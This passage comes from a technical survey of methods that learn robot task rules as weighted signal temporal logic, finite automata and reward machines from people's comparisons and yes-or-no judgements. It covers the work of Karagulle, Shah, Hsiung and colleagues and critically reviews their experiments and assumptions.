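A designer can make u smaller by scaling up all the outermost weights, which makes every candidate more confident without changing its ranking. With u = 0.1, the bound allows no contradictions in 12 answers. But in simulations, small values of u led to overfitting. A single contradicted answer nearly eliminated a candidate, many candidates that fitted all the answers remained nearly tied, and the one the learner picked did poorly on new pairs. Karagulle and colleagues therefore used values between 0.32 and 0.46. With these values, the learner found the correct weights in fewer than 12 questions.

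Professional racing drivers created the drives by completing two scenarios, a pedestrian crossing and a highway overtaking manoeuvre, 17 times each in styles such as "aggressive" and "cautious". This gives 136 possible pairs per scenario. The learner was tested in 100 simulated runs per scenario, with a simulated teacher who made no mistakes and whose weights were among the candidates. It needed a median of 10 questions in both scenarios, compared with 25.5 for the crossing and 24 for overtaking when questions were chosen at random. When the teacher's weights were not among the candidates, the learned weights still matched the teacher's answers for 88% of all pairs at the crossing and 83% in overtaking.

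Eleven people then took part in a study in a full driving simulator with its motion switched off. They sat in the driver's seat, watched pairs of recorded drives, one drive after the other, and chose the better one in each pair. Each scenario had up to 12 questions for learning and three for testing, and took less than 20 minutes. Karagulle and colleagues discarded one person's overtaking data, which left 21 cases.

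The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the test answers. Agreement on the test answers was 86% in the 17 cases where the learner reached its confidence threshold, and below 34% in three of the other four. Low confidence is therefore a useful warning sign, though four cases are few. Each of the three test questions compared the drive that the learner ranked highest with the lowest-ranked, the middle-ranked or a random drive. These questions test whether people preferred the top-ranked drive, but give little evidence about the rest of the ranking. Only the simulations compared questions chosen by information gain with random ones.

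The study also showed that a drive can rank highly while barely satisfying a safety rule. Under one participant's learned weights, a drive ranked fourth of 17, but adding a little random noise to its recorded signals made it break the rule and fall to last place. The sign guarantee applies only to the signals the learner receives, so a highly ranked drive might still break the rule if the car's sensors or brakes were slightly off.

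### An exact search for the best weights

Random sampling can miss the best weights, and a gradient search can get stuck. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) instead turns the search into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole-number variables record which part of a formula determines each minimum or maximum. Solvers for these programs can prove that a solution is the best possible.

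The obstacle is that weights multiply each other. If "always" contains an "and", the value of a condition is multiplied by the weight of its time step and then by its weight within the "and", and a product of two unknowns is not linear. Logarithms turn products into sums:

log(w₁ · w₂ · r) = log w₁ + log w₂ + log r

The solver can treat log w₁ and log w₂ as its unknowns, since r is known from the recorded run. Logarithms also preserve order, so they don't change which value is smallest or largest. But they are defined only for positive numbers, and even a run that satisfies the whole rule usually produces some negative intermediate values.

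The paper removes those values first, in a step it calls structural pruning. For example, take the rule "at some step from 3 to 5, the signal lies between 0 and 5", and a signal whose values at those steps are −1, 4 and 2. The margins are −1, 1 and 2, and with one weight per step the score is

max(−w₃, w₄, 2 · w₅)

Since the weights are positive, the first term can never be the largest, so the program can delete it. This leaves max(w₄, 2 · w₅), whose logarithm is max(log w₄, log w₅ + 0.69). In a run that satisfies the rule, any negative part must lie inside an "or" or "eventually" that also has a positive part, so the program can always delete it. For a run that violates the rule, the program deletes the positive parts instead and works with absolute values. The paper proves that neither step changes which weights are best.

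The new method also accepts demonstrations and complete rankings, which it splits into pairs. Karagulle and colleagues first tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach region A or region B within 10 seconds, then region C in the next 10, while avoiding an unsafe area. They generated ten trajectories, grouped them into five pairs and made up a preference for each pair. They then made a second set with one preference reversed and a third with all five reversed. For each set, the method learned weights, and a planner looked for the trajectory with the highest weighted robustness. If any possible trajectory scores above zero, so does the highest-scoring one, which means the plan obeys the rule whatever the preferences. The three sets led to three different routes, so the method can respond to a single changed preference. However, no people took part, and five pairs are too few to show how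 accurately the method captures anyone's preferences.

The second test used Formula 1 motor racing, where the finishing order serves as the ranking. The formula had five parts: laps completed, starting position, gap to the car ahead, lap times and pit stops. The method learned the weights from the 2021, 2022 and 2024 races at Monza and then ranked the cars in the 2025 race. Its inputs included lap times from the 2025 race itself, so the ranking was not a forecast made before the start. The figures are the percentages of pairs of cars ranked in the correct order, compared with the average result of random sampling.

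| Formula and cars | Training, random | Training, new method | 2025 race, random | 2025 race, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five parts, finishers only | 86.7 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| All five parts, all cars | 81.2 | 85.3 | 78.8 | 85.3 |
| Without lap times, finishers only | 86.7 | 93.9 | 82.5 | 81.7 |
| Without lap times, all cars | 81.3 | 90.2 | 78.9 | 64.7 |

The new method always fitted the training races better, even though the solver stopped after four hours without guaranteeing an optimum. On the 2025 race it did better in only one of four cases, and that lead was smaller than the usual variation between random samples. In the last row, it fitted the old races closely but did much worse on the new one. The weights that best fit past answers may therefore not predict new ones well, especially if the formula leaves out something important.

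The paper also uses the learned weights to judge what matters in a race. Among finishers, it ranks starting position first and lap times second, but when all cars are included, it ranks lap times first. But the 2024 paper warns that the size of a weight is hard to interpret, because the part with the smaller weight tends to determine the score under "and", while the part with the larger weight tends to determine it under "or".

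### What depends on the written formula

All these methods assume that some set of weights can reproduce a person's ranking. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, show that this assumption can fail even for very simple formulas. Their example joins two rules with "and" and scores four runs, whose margins on the two rules are (8, 1/8), (2, 1/2), (1/2, 2) and (1/8, 8). The paper lists seven of the 24 possible rankings as ones the weights can produce, but recomputing the scores gives only six.

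This is because taking the minimum favors runs that balance the two rules. To rank the first run above the second, the second rule's weight must be more than 16 times the first rule's. To rank the fourth run above the second, it must be less than a quarter of the first rule's. No weights meet both conditions. The formula therefore cannot represent a passenger who likes either going fast with a wide gap or crawling close by, but dislikes the compromise, however many questions the passenger answers.

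Extra weights allow new rankings only if they are added in the right place. If the expert writes the same formula twice and joins the copies with "or", the rule means the same as before, but the weights can now produce all 24 rankings. Joining the copies with "and" adds as many weights but no new rankings. In the 2024 driving study, Karagulle and colleagues had already added comfort rules on acceleration and sudden jolts that every reasonable drive satisfies, purely to give the learner more weights to adjust. An expert who writes a formula thus decides which behaviour is safe and also, perhaps without noticing, which preferences the car can learn. Before anyone answers a question, a test from Karagulle and colleagues, again a mixed-integer program, can confirm that a formula can produce every ranking of a given set of safe runs.

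The 2025 paper acknowledges that its method needs an expert to write the formula, and suggests that language models might in future translate plain descriptions into STL. The learner cannot correct a mistake in the formula. If the expert forbids something harmless, every run that does it stays below every run that doesn't, even if all the users prefer it. The learner also cannot add a missing rule. Suppose the formula for the hospital robot says only that it must eventually deliver the medicine. The weights on the time steps can favour early or late deliveries, but none of them refers to knocking, so the nurse's answers cannot teach the robot to knock first unless the learner can infer the rule itself.

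## Learning a goal automaton from labels and comparisons

Ameesh Shah and colleagues developed a method that infers the rule as a DFA, so no expert has to write a formula first. Their learner combines comparisons with membership queries, which are yes-or-no questions about a single word.

### How a comparison rules out a goal

A ranking shows which runs are better than others, but not which are good enough. Shah and colleagues connect the two with one assumption: a run that fails the goal is always worse than a run that achieves it, unless the person cannot compare the two. Let φ(x) be 1 if the word x satisfies the goal φ, and 0 if it does not. The assumption is then

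if x ≼ y, then φ(x) ≤ φ(y)

They call a preorder with this property a membership-respecting preference. If a person prefers y to x, any goal that includes x must also include y. If x and y are equally good, the goal must include both or neither. An answer of "incomparable" doesn't rule out any goals.

The table applies five candidate goals to three words from the corridor.

| Candidate goal | – A – B | – B – A | – B – A – B |
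|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B (lenient reading) | yes | no | yes |
| A, then B, with no B before A (strict reading) | yes | no | no |
| B, then A | no | yes | yes |
| Everything is acceptable | yes | yes | yes |
| Nothing is acceptable | no | no | no |

Suppose the person prefers the word – A – B to the word – B – A. This preference eliminates "B, then A" because it accepts the worse word and rejects the better one.

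Comparisons distinguish some pairs of goals better than others. "A, then B" and "B, then A" each accept a word that the other rejects, so if the learner asks for a comparison of those two words, any answer except "incomparable" eliminates at least one of the goals. But every run that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the lenient one, so a comparison may eliminate neither reading.

The assumption can also fail. One robot may deliver medicine promptly without knocking, while another knocks but arrives an hour late. A nurse may prefer the first even if she thinks only the second did the task properly. Her answer would make the learner discard the correct goal.

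### Why some yes-or-no answers are necessary

No comparison can eliminate the last two goals in the table. "Everything is acceptable" gives every word the value 1 and "nothing is acceptable" gives every word the value 0, so φ(x) ≤ φ(y) holds for any pair. The learner needs at least one "no" label to rule out the first and one "yes" label to rule out the second.

A ranking can nevertheless save many membership queries. If a person has ranked N words from worst to best without ties, the goal must include the best k words and exclude the rest, for some k from 0 to N. A membership query about the middle word halves the possibilities, so about log₂ N queries find the boundary, or about 10 for 1,000 words. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper limit of log₂ N + 2 for this kind of search. If the person calls every pair incomparable, the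 learner may have to ask about all 1,000 words.

However, producing the ranking by sorting N words takes roughly N log₂ N comparisons, which is about 10,000 for 1,000 words. *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) adapts the procedure to people who make mistakes. Its learner sorts the items, divides the list into groups, asks several yes-or-no questions about a group and takes the majority answer. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) aims to avoid unnecessary sorting by using another form of feedback to find roughly where the boundary lies.

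Even a perfect ranking of 1,000 words is not enough to identify a temporal goal, because there are infinitely many possible words, and many automata agree on any given 1,000 but differ on others.

### Searching for an automaton that fits

Shah and colleagues therefore search over automata instead of sorting the words. The learner finds automata that fit all the answers so far, trying those with few states first. It then asks a question that should separate the candidates, adds the answer, and repeats until only one remains. Finally, it checks the result with an equivalence query and uses any counterexample as further data.

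The candidates come from a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints, or proves that none exist. The approach builds on an existing method for finding a DFA with k states from accepted and rejected words. The learner arranges the words in a tree, where words that begin alike share a branch, and the solver assigns one of the k states to each node. Two nodes with the same state must lead to the same next state on the same label, and an accepted word cannot end in the same state as a rejected one. If no assignment works, the learner tries a larger k.

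Shah and colleagues add constraints for the comparisons. Let x(w, j) be true if word w ends in state j, and let z(j) be true if state j is accepting. If the person prefers v to w, then for all states i and j

(x(w, j) ∧ x(v, i)) ⇒ (z(j) ⇒ z(i))

A comparison requires that if the worse word ends in an accepting state, the better word does too. In the corridor automaton, – B – A ends in q₁ and – A – B ends in q₂. A preference for – A – B therefore means that q₂ must be accepting if q₁ is, but neither has to be. An automaton with a single state satisfies every such constraint, whether it accepts everything or nothing. A learner that started with the smallest automaton and asked only for comparisons would therefore never get beyond one state.

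### Deciding what to ask

The designer gives each membership query a cost a and each comparison a cost b, and the total cost is

a · (number of membership queries) + b · (number of comparisons)

If people find yes-or-no judgements difficult, a should be high. There are too many possible sequences of questions to find the least demanding one, so the learner uses a shortcut. It takes two candidate automata and up to four words that distinguish them. From these words, it picks the membership query and the comparison that would eliminate the most candidates in the worst case.

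To choose between these two questions, it uses a bandit algorithm, a standard method for choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain results. The algorithm measures each question by a loss:

loss = (cost of this question / cost of the more expensive kind) × (share of candidates that remain)

Two simple rules, which the paper calls experts, estimate the loss in advance. The pessimistic expert assumes the least helpful answer other than "incomparable". The historical expert uses the average loss from earlier questions of the same kind, so it accounts for how often a person answers "incomparable". The learner picks one expert at random, favouring the one with the better record, and then picks a question at random, favouring those with lower estimated loss. In the long run, its loss is not much higher than if it had always followed the better expert. Shah and colleagues also show that,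 if the true goal is among the candidates, the learner finds it after a finite number of questions with probability 1.

But a query can have a low loss without eliminating any candidates. Suppose the loss weights a membership query four times as heavily as a comparison. A membership query that eliminates half the candidates then has a loss of 0.5, while a comparison that eliminates none has a loss of 0.25, so the algorithm can favour the comparison.

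People's answers may also contradict each other. Their comparisons may form a cycle, which the learner can find by checking the ranking. Or a person may prefer one word to another but then say that only the less preferred word satisfies the goal. No automaton then fits all the answers, and the SAT solver can return a set of conflicting constraints, called an unsatisfiable core. The learner then drops the answers behind these constraints or asks the person to correct them. The core usually includes correct answers too, so dropping all of it wastes some of the person's work. Some mistakes cause no contradiction. If a person gives one wrong yes-or-no answer that conflicts with no comparison, a larger automaton can always fit it. Shah and colleagues suggest asking some redundant test questions at the end to catch such errors.

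### Tests with simulated teachers

No people took part in the experiments. In the main one, a robot moved around a grid with coloured tiles. It started with the rules that it must avoid lava and reach a charger, and it had to learn that after touching water it must visit a dryer before the charger. The simulated teacher ranked words at random, subject to the linking assumption, and labelled about a tenth of pairs incomparable. It answered each equivalence query for a wrong automaton with a random word for which that automaton and the true one gave different results.

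A comparison always cost 1, while the cost of a membership query doubled from one test to the next. As the membership cost rose, the learner used an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for each membership query it avoided. Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L\*, needed 11 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries. With a membership cost of 4, the new method needed fewer membership queries than L\* and the same number of equivalence queries, but more questions overall.

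In the second experiment, a new car has to learn thresholds for how long its owner is willing to wait to reach a destination and how close to other cars the owner is comfortable driving. Across 100 randomly generated goals of this kind, avoiding one membership query took an average of 2.4 comparisons. (The paper's text says 2.4 "membership queries", which is evidently a slip.) At a low membership cost, adding comparisons sometimes increased the number of membership queries. On these averages, the exchange is worthwhile only if a yes-or-no judgement is more than about twice as burdensome as a comparison.

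The appendix reports results for the Tomita languages, seven small automata often used as a benchmark. The fourth accepts any sequence without three zeros in a row. This time the simulated teacher's ranking reflected more than success and failure. For example, failed sequences ranked higher if they had taken longer to become hopeless. The table gives averages over 20 trials with a membership cost of 8. The last two columns apply the cost formula to these averages and leave out equivalence queries, which both methods used equally often.

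| Language | Membership queries, alone | Membership queries, mixed | Comparisons, mixed | Total cost, alone | Total cost, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 28.8 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 15.9 | 58.4 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 132.8 | 138.7 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91.2 | 42.7 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.1 | 53.6 | 47.3 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 149.6 | 176.3 |

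Adding comparisons to membership queries more than halved the cost of learning language 5 but raised it for languages 4 and 7, even though the mixed method was designed to keep this cost low. The learner's tolerance for uninformative comparisons may partly explain the increase. When both kinds of question cost the same, membership queries alone had a lower total cost for all seven languages.

Larger automata required many more questions. Shah and colleagues extended language 4 to longer runs of zeros, which increased the automaton to six states. With a membership cost of 8, the learner needed about 24 membership queries and 219 comparisons. In another test, the automaton checked whether a word's length was a multiple of a given number. At 40 states, the learner needed only 11 membership queries and 31 comparisons, but also about 23 equivalence queries, which are more demanding.

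In a separate test on language 6, the simulated teacher answered some questions incorrectly. The learner could still identify the automaton, but it needed more questions as the error rate rose.

### Whether people compare more reliably than they judge

The case for mixing the two kinds of question depends on people finding comparisons easier or answering them more accurately. Shah and colleagues cite three studies for this, but none of them compared preferences with yes-or-no judgements.

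*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) describes comparisons as more accurate but less informative than demonstrations. Many of the study's participants had trouble steering a robot arm by keyboard, which makes demonstrations inaccurate but does not affect whether people can judge a finished run.

In *Beyond Likert ratings*, Burton, Burton and colleagues (2021) had 73 children and 72 adults assess how trustworthy faces looked. Some participants rated each face on a five-point scale, while others picked the most and least trustworthy of five faces. Individuals who picked faces were more consistent from one session to the next, but when the researchers averaged the adults' answers, the ratings were slightly more reliable (0.98 against 0.95). The study measured consistency rather than accuracy because there was no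 correct answer to check against.

The third study, *Pairwise comparison versus Likert scale for biomedical image assessment*, did have a correct answer, because its researchers had blurred a chest X-ray by known amounts. Agreement with the true sharpness was 1.0 for pairwise comparisons and 0.83 for scores on a ten-point scale. But it rose to 0.99 once the scores were ranked, so the readers put the images in nearly the right order with either method.

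Other research favours comparisons over scores. In *How subjective CT image quality assessment becomes surprisingly reliable*, six observers agreed with each other more when they compared scans than when they rated them on a five-point scale. The difference was largest for scans of similar quality, where agreement rose from 0.276 to 0.562. Nihar Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven online experiments with 100 people each. Some participants estimated quantities, such as the distance between two cities, and others said which of two quantities was larger. When the researchers converted the distance estimates into comparisons, 46% were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons. For spelling mistakes in a text, the error rates were closer, at 46% and 40%. Direct comparison had the lower error rate in all seven experiments and was faster.

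These results make the premise plausible, but scoring something on a scale is different from checking whether it followed a rule. People who score have to decide what a 3 out of 5 means and apply it consistently, which they don't have to do for a yes-or-no question like "did the robot touch the lava?" Comparing two robot runs also requires watching both. If watching takes most of the time, a comparison could take about twice as long as a membership query, and the Tomita results suggest that the learner should then use membership queries alone.

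### Training a robot with yes-or-no judgements

*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) describes teaching a robot a temporal goal without comparisons, using demonstrations and yes-or-no judgements of runs that the robot performed itself. The learner keeps a probability for each of many LTL formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses joined by "and", and each clause requires that something always hold, that something eventually happen, or that one event come before another.

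When the teacher accepts a run that satisfies several formulas, the learner favours the more restrictive ones, doubling a formula's likelihood for each extra clause. Suppose the task is to set a table, and the two candidate formulas are "place the bowl, and never the fork" and "place the bowl, but only after the plate, and never the fork". A demonstration that places the plate and then the bowl fits both, but it doubles the odds of the second formula over the first. If the demonstrator put the plate first by chance, this shifts the learner towards the wrong formula.

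Questions can correct this. The learner looks for the run whose probability of being acceptable is, by its estimate, closest to 50%. In the paper's example, the formula without the plate has a probability of 0.7 and the one with the plate 0.3. Placing the plate and then the bowl is certain to be acceptable, and placing the fork is certain not to be. Placing only the bowl has a 70% chance of being acceptable, so the robot does that and asks whether it was.

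The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks with up to five places to visit and five to avoid, with 200 runs for each number of questions from one to six. They compared it with a learner that received extra demonstrations and one that performed random runs. The question-asking learner came closest to the true formula. The learner with extra demonstrations was about as confident but less often right, possibly because repeated demonstrations led it to add rules the task did not have.

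In one study, 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video link, taught a real robot arm to arrange up to five objects on a dinner table. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three runs. The robot then made no mistakes in three test runs for each participant, although its most probable formula was exactly right for only 16 of the 27. The test runs could not reveal errors such as treating an optional fork as compulsory, because the robot would still set the table acceptably. The study shows that people can give useful yes-or-no judgements of whole runs, at least for a short task that the experimenters had explained to them, but not how much the questions helped, because no group gave only demonstrations.

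Five inputs were enough partly because the template excluded most possible goals. It cannot express a rule such as "visit the dryer again each time you touch water", which a small automaton can represent.

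## Learning a reward machine from comparisons

Shah and colleagues needed yes-or-no answers (membership queries) as well as comparisons because, under their assumption, a person may prefer one failure to another. Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, drop the membership queries by making the stronger assumption that every word has an output, such as a reward, and that the teacher compares words only by their outputs. A strict preference then proves that two words have different outputs, and a tie proves that they have the same output. Their algorithm, REMAP, learns a reward machine from these comparisons and equivalence queries. It modifies L\*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA.

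### How L\* builds an automaton

Suppose a hospital robot should make exactly one delivery and then stop. The letter b stands for a step on which it makes a delivery, and a for a step on which it doesn't. The goal is the set of words with any number of a's followed by a single b, such as b, ab and aab. The learner is given the two letters but not the goal.

Two prefixes (beginnings of a word) can share a state if every possible suffix (continuation) gives them the same result. The learner cannot try every suffix, so it keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix it has tried. An entry is 1 if the prefix followed by the suffix satisfies the goal, and 0 if not. The learner fills in the entries with membership queries. It treats two prefixes with identical rows as the same state until it finds a suffix that gives them different results.

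At first the only prefix and the only suffix are the empty word, which gets a 0 because the robot hasn't delivered anything. The table also needs a row for each one-letter extension of a prefix, to show where that letter leads. The extension a gets 0 and b gets 1. No prefix has a row of 1 yet, so b leads to a state the learner doesn't have, and the table is not "closed". The learner makes b a prefix and asks about its extensions, ba and bb.

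| Row | Kind | Followed by nothing |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | prefix | 0 |
| b | prefix | 1 |
| a | extension | 0 |
| ba | extension | 0 |
| bb | extension | 0 |

Every extension now matches a prefix, so the table is closed. It must also be "consistent", meaning that if two prefixes have the same row, adding the same letter to both must give identical rows. The two prefixes here have different rows, so the table is consistent. The learner builds an automaton with one state for each prefix. Since ba and bb have the same row as the empty word, any step after a delivery leads back to the start state.

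This first hypothesis is wrong, because it accepts bab, in which the robot delivers twice. In reply to an equivalence query, the teacher returns bab as a counterexample, and the learner adds bab and its beginnings to the prefixes. The table is now inconsistent because the empty word and ba both have a row of 0, but appending b gives 1 for the empty word and 0 for ba. The learner therefore adds the suffix b as a column to separate them.

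| Row | Followed by nothing | Followed by b | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), a | 0 | 1 | still to deliver |
| b | 1 | 0 | delivered |
| ba, bab, bb, baa, baba, babb | 0 | 0 | did something after delivering |

The three different rows give three states, and the teacher confirms that this automaton is correct. L\* has used 14 membership queries, one for each different word in the table, and two equivalence queries.

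### Unknowns in place of values

A comparison can show that b is worth more than a, but not that b is worth 1. REMAP therefore gives each word in the table a variable for its unknown output and records the teacher's answers as constraints on these variables. If the teacher calls two words equal, the learner merges their variables into one, a step called unification. There are never more variables left than possible outputs, so the learner can compare rows as L\* does.

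In the hospital example, the teacher ranks a equal to the empty word and prefers b to both. The learner writes x for the first two and y for b, with the constraint y > x. The row for b matches no prefix's row, so b becomes a prefix. The words ba and bb tie with the empty word, so the learner writes x for them too. The table is now closed and consistent, and has the same structure as the first L\* table, with x in place of 0 and y in place of 1.

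To turn this into a machine with actual outputs, REMAP passes the constraints to a solver. If the possible outputs are 0 and 1, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which gives the same wrong hypothesis as before. The teacher returns the counterexample bab with its correct output, 0. The learner ranks the new words, finds the inconsistency, adds the suffix b and gets the same three states.

If the possible outputs had been 0, 1 and 2, three solutions would have fitted: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2. The learner would have had to pick one and check it with equivalence queries.

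REMAP attaches each output to a state, whereas a reward machine attaches rewards to transitions. Either form can represent the other, so a final conversion step produces the reward machine.

### How many questions REMAP needs

Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP always ends with the smallest correct machine if the teacher's answers are consistent. For a machine with n states and r possible outputs, REMAP needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries. A wrong hypothesis has too few states or a wrong output, so each counterexample leads the learner to a new state or fixes the value of one more variable. The limit in the hospital example is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 queries, and REMAP used two.

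The number of comparisons depends on how many words the table contains, because the learner sorts them all from worst to best. It uses quicksort, which picks a word at random, compares the others with it, and repeats this within the better and worse groups. If the longest counterexample has m letters and there are c possible labels, the table contains at most

(n + m(n + r − 1)) · (1 + c) · n

words. The first factor counts the prefixes, of which each counterexample can add up to m. The second adds the c extensions of each prefix, and the third is the maximum number of suffixes. For fixed c and r, the number of comparisons is O(mn² ln(mn²)), so it grows only slightly faster than m times the square of n.

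The corridor automaton has four states, four labels and two outputs (accept and reject). With counterexamples of up to five letters, the limit is (4 + 5 · 5) · 5 · 4 = 580 words. Sorting 580 items takes roughly 5,000 comparisons if they all differ.

Most words tie, however, so sorting takes far fewer comparisons. For a table of 580 words with only two outputs, comparing every word with the same fixed word would be enough, and would take 579 comparisons. In Hsiung and colleagues' experiments, the number of comparisons for a table of N words closely followed 0.2114 · N ln N, which gives about 780 for 580 words. L\* would need 580 membership queries for the same table, so on this estimate REMAP needs about a third more queries.

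The number of labels is a more serious problem. A label is a set of events, so each event that can be true or false doubles the number of possible labels. Two events give four labels, and ten give 1,024. That increase would raise the limit in the example from 580 words to 118,900. If at most one event can be true at a time, as in the corridor, each new event adds only one label.

An exact equivalence query is possible only if the teacher has the correct machine in a form that a program can compare with the learner's. In the second version of REMAP, the teacher tests each hypothesis on random words instead. The kth test uses at least

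(1/ε) · (ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

words. With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine then gives the wrong output for at most a share ε of the words drawn in this way. If ε and d are both 5%, the five tests that the corridor automaton could require use 74, 88, 102, 116 and 130 words, or 510 in total. The teacher has to know the correct output for each of them. For a person, this could mean answering hundreds of membership queries, the very questions that the comparisons replaced.

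### Fourteen simulated tasks

The experiments used simulated teachers that had the correct reward machine and made no mistakes. The tasks came from two grid worlds common in research on reward machines. The four OfficeWorld tasks include taking coffee and mail to a certain room and patrolling a set of rooms. In the ten CraftWorld tasks, based on the game Minecraft, the agent collects materials and makes tools in a certain order while avoiding hazards.

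Hsiung and colleagues first had to repair six of the CraftWorld machines, which came from earlier research. If two events happened on the same step, these machines had two possible next states, so they weren't deterministic. Even specialists can evidently make mistakes when writing a reward machine by hand.

With exact equivalence queries, REMAP found the right machine every time, as the proof guarantees. Hsiung and colleagues also ran it with random tests, 100 times per task, and counted a machine as correct if it agreed with the true one on every word in a test set of about 35,000 to 24.6 million words. The share of correct machines approached 100% on all 14 tasks as they increased the number of words per random test, from as few as 25. REMAP needed considerably more comparisons with random tests than with exact queries.

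They then trained a policy with reinforcement learning on each learned machine and measured its regret, the difference in average reward between it and a policy trained on the true machine. The regret fell to zero as the tests grew larger. Each policy took 200,000 environment steps to train in OfficeWorld and 2 million in CraftWorld. REMAP itself used no environment steps, because it makes up the words it asks about.

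This saves environment steps but can produce strange questions. The learner combines prefixes and suffixes without checking whether a robot could produce the result, so a person may have to compare words in which the robot is at the desk and in the kitchen at once.

### What the teacher's answers must look like

REMAP has no way to correct a wrong answer. Suppose a nurse teaching the hospital robot mistakenly says that ba is as good as b. The learner then gives ba the variable y. Sorting rarely collects the same information twice, so the mistake may go unnoticed. If a later answer ties ba with the empty word, the learner merges x and y, and the constraint y > x becomes x > x, which the solver cannot satisfy. A person who makes one mistake per 1,000 comparisons has a 46% chance of answering 780 without error. Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent answers to future work. The teacher must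 also be able to rank every pair, so REMAP cannot learn from someone whose preferences form only a partial order.

REMAP's teacher compares two words by the outputs of the states in which they end. People can probably do this if each state belongs to a class such as "safe", "risky" or "fatal". But in a reward machine, the output is the reward for the last step, not the total. For example, the corridor machine gives a reward of 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 on every other step, so the word – A – B ends with a reward of 1. If the robot then waits for one more step, the word becomes – A – B – and ends with a reward of 0, the same as a run straight into the hazard. REMAP's teacher must call the completed run and the hazard run equally good, which hardly anyone would do after watching them.

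A ranking also cannot determine the size of the rewards. A machine with outputs 0 and 5 ranks all words in the same order as an otherwise identical machine with outputs 0 and 1. REMAP gets the values from the counterexamples, and its theorems assume that the teacher gives the correct output with each one. A counterexample therefore includes a label, such as "the word bab has output 0", so the method doesn't learn from preferences alone.

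### Whether people can check a learned rule

An exact equivalence query would require a person to check a whole machine. Two experiments with signal temporal logic suggest this is difficult. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether sets of rules would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a capture-the-flag game on a grid. Their average accuracy was 45%. They were biased towards approving the rules, which made them more accurate on valid sets than on invalid ones. This bias would be particularly harmful in an equivalence query, because the learner stops as soon as the teacher approves a machine.

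*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications of 43 to 97 symbols. The agent won if it reached its target within 30 steps without coming within one square of any of its opponents, which didn't move. A specification was valid if the agent would win in every run that obeyed it.

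One group only had to answer. The other two first had to draw runs that obeyed the specification, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, a program rejected any run that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw runs, no checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
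| Draw runs, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and neither was the effect of familiarity with formal methods. All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the overall average was only 65%, even after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who gave up. In the group without checking, 34% of the runs broke the rules they were meant to obey.

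Drawing runs correctly didn't always lead to the right answer. For invalid specifications, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn runs that obeyed the rules. Three winning runs don't rule out a losing one, and anyone checking a reward machine has the same problem. A machine with four states may well be easier to understand than a formula with at least 43 symbols, but neither experiment tested a reward machine.

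Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could find edge cases and show them to people. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) uses a similar idea to avoid equivalence queries when learning LTLf formulas. Its learner lists all formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It then picks two, finds a word that satisfies only one of them, and queries whether that word is acceptable. If no such word exists, the two formulas are equivalent and the learner discards one without a query.

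They tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a simulated teacher. The learner identified every target when it compared all the remaining candidates. After ten initial labelled words, it needed an average of 6.2 more with arbitrary words, or 2.5 more with only words that could occur in a given environment. However, the learner was given the size of each target formula to within one symbol, and no target had a size above seven. The teacher also answers membership queries instead of making comparisons, so it doesn't have to check a whole formula.

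*PALS*, by Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues, still uses comparisons. It extends L\* to learn policies for games, and searches for moves that the teacher, a program, would prefer to those of the current hypothesis. If the hypothesis violates a safety rule written in LTL, the system corrects the teacher, so the teacher's preferences can change during learning.

### Comparing runs by their total reward

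Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024), in *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, remove the requirement that the teacher compare only final outputs. A quantitative automaton gives each word a value calculated from the outputs of all the states it passes through. Their algorithm, QUINTIC, can use a sum, a discounted sum, a product or, as in REMAP, the final output alone. With a sum, the corridor run that succeeds and then waits still has a value of 1 and the run into the hazard has a value of 0, so the successful run ranks higher, as it should. The learner must be told in advance which calculation the teacher uses.

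A comparison of totals may not show which states have equal outputs. The reward for the last step is the total after it minus the total before it. Suppose one run's total rises from 4 to 6 on its last step, and another's rises from 0 to 1. The first run earned more on that step, 2 against 1. If the second run's total had risen from 0 to 3 instead, the first would have earned less, 2 against 3. In both cases, the first run is ahead before and after the step and both totals rise, so every comparison between these runs, with or without their last steps, has the same answer. The learner therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. In other situations, it can infer which run earned more on the last step. For example, if the first run was behind before that step and ahead after it, it must have earned more.

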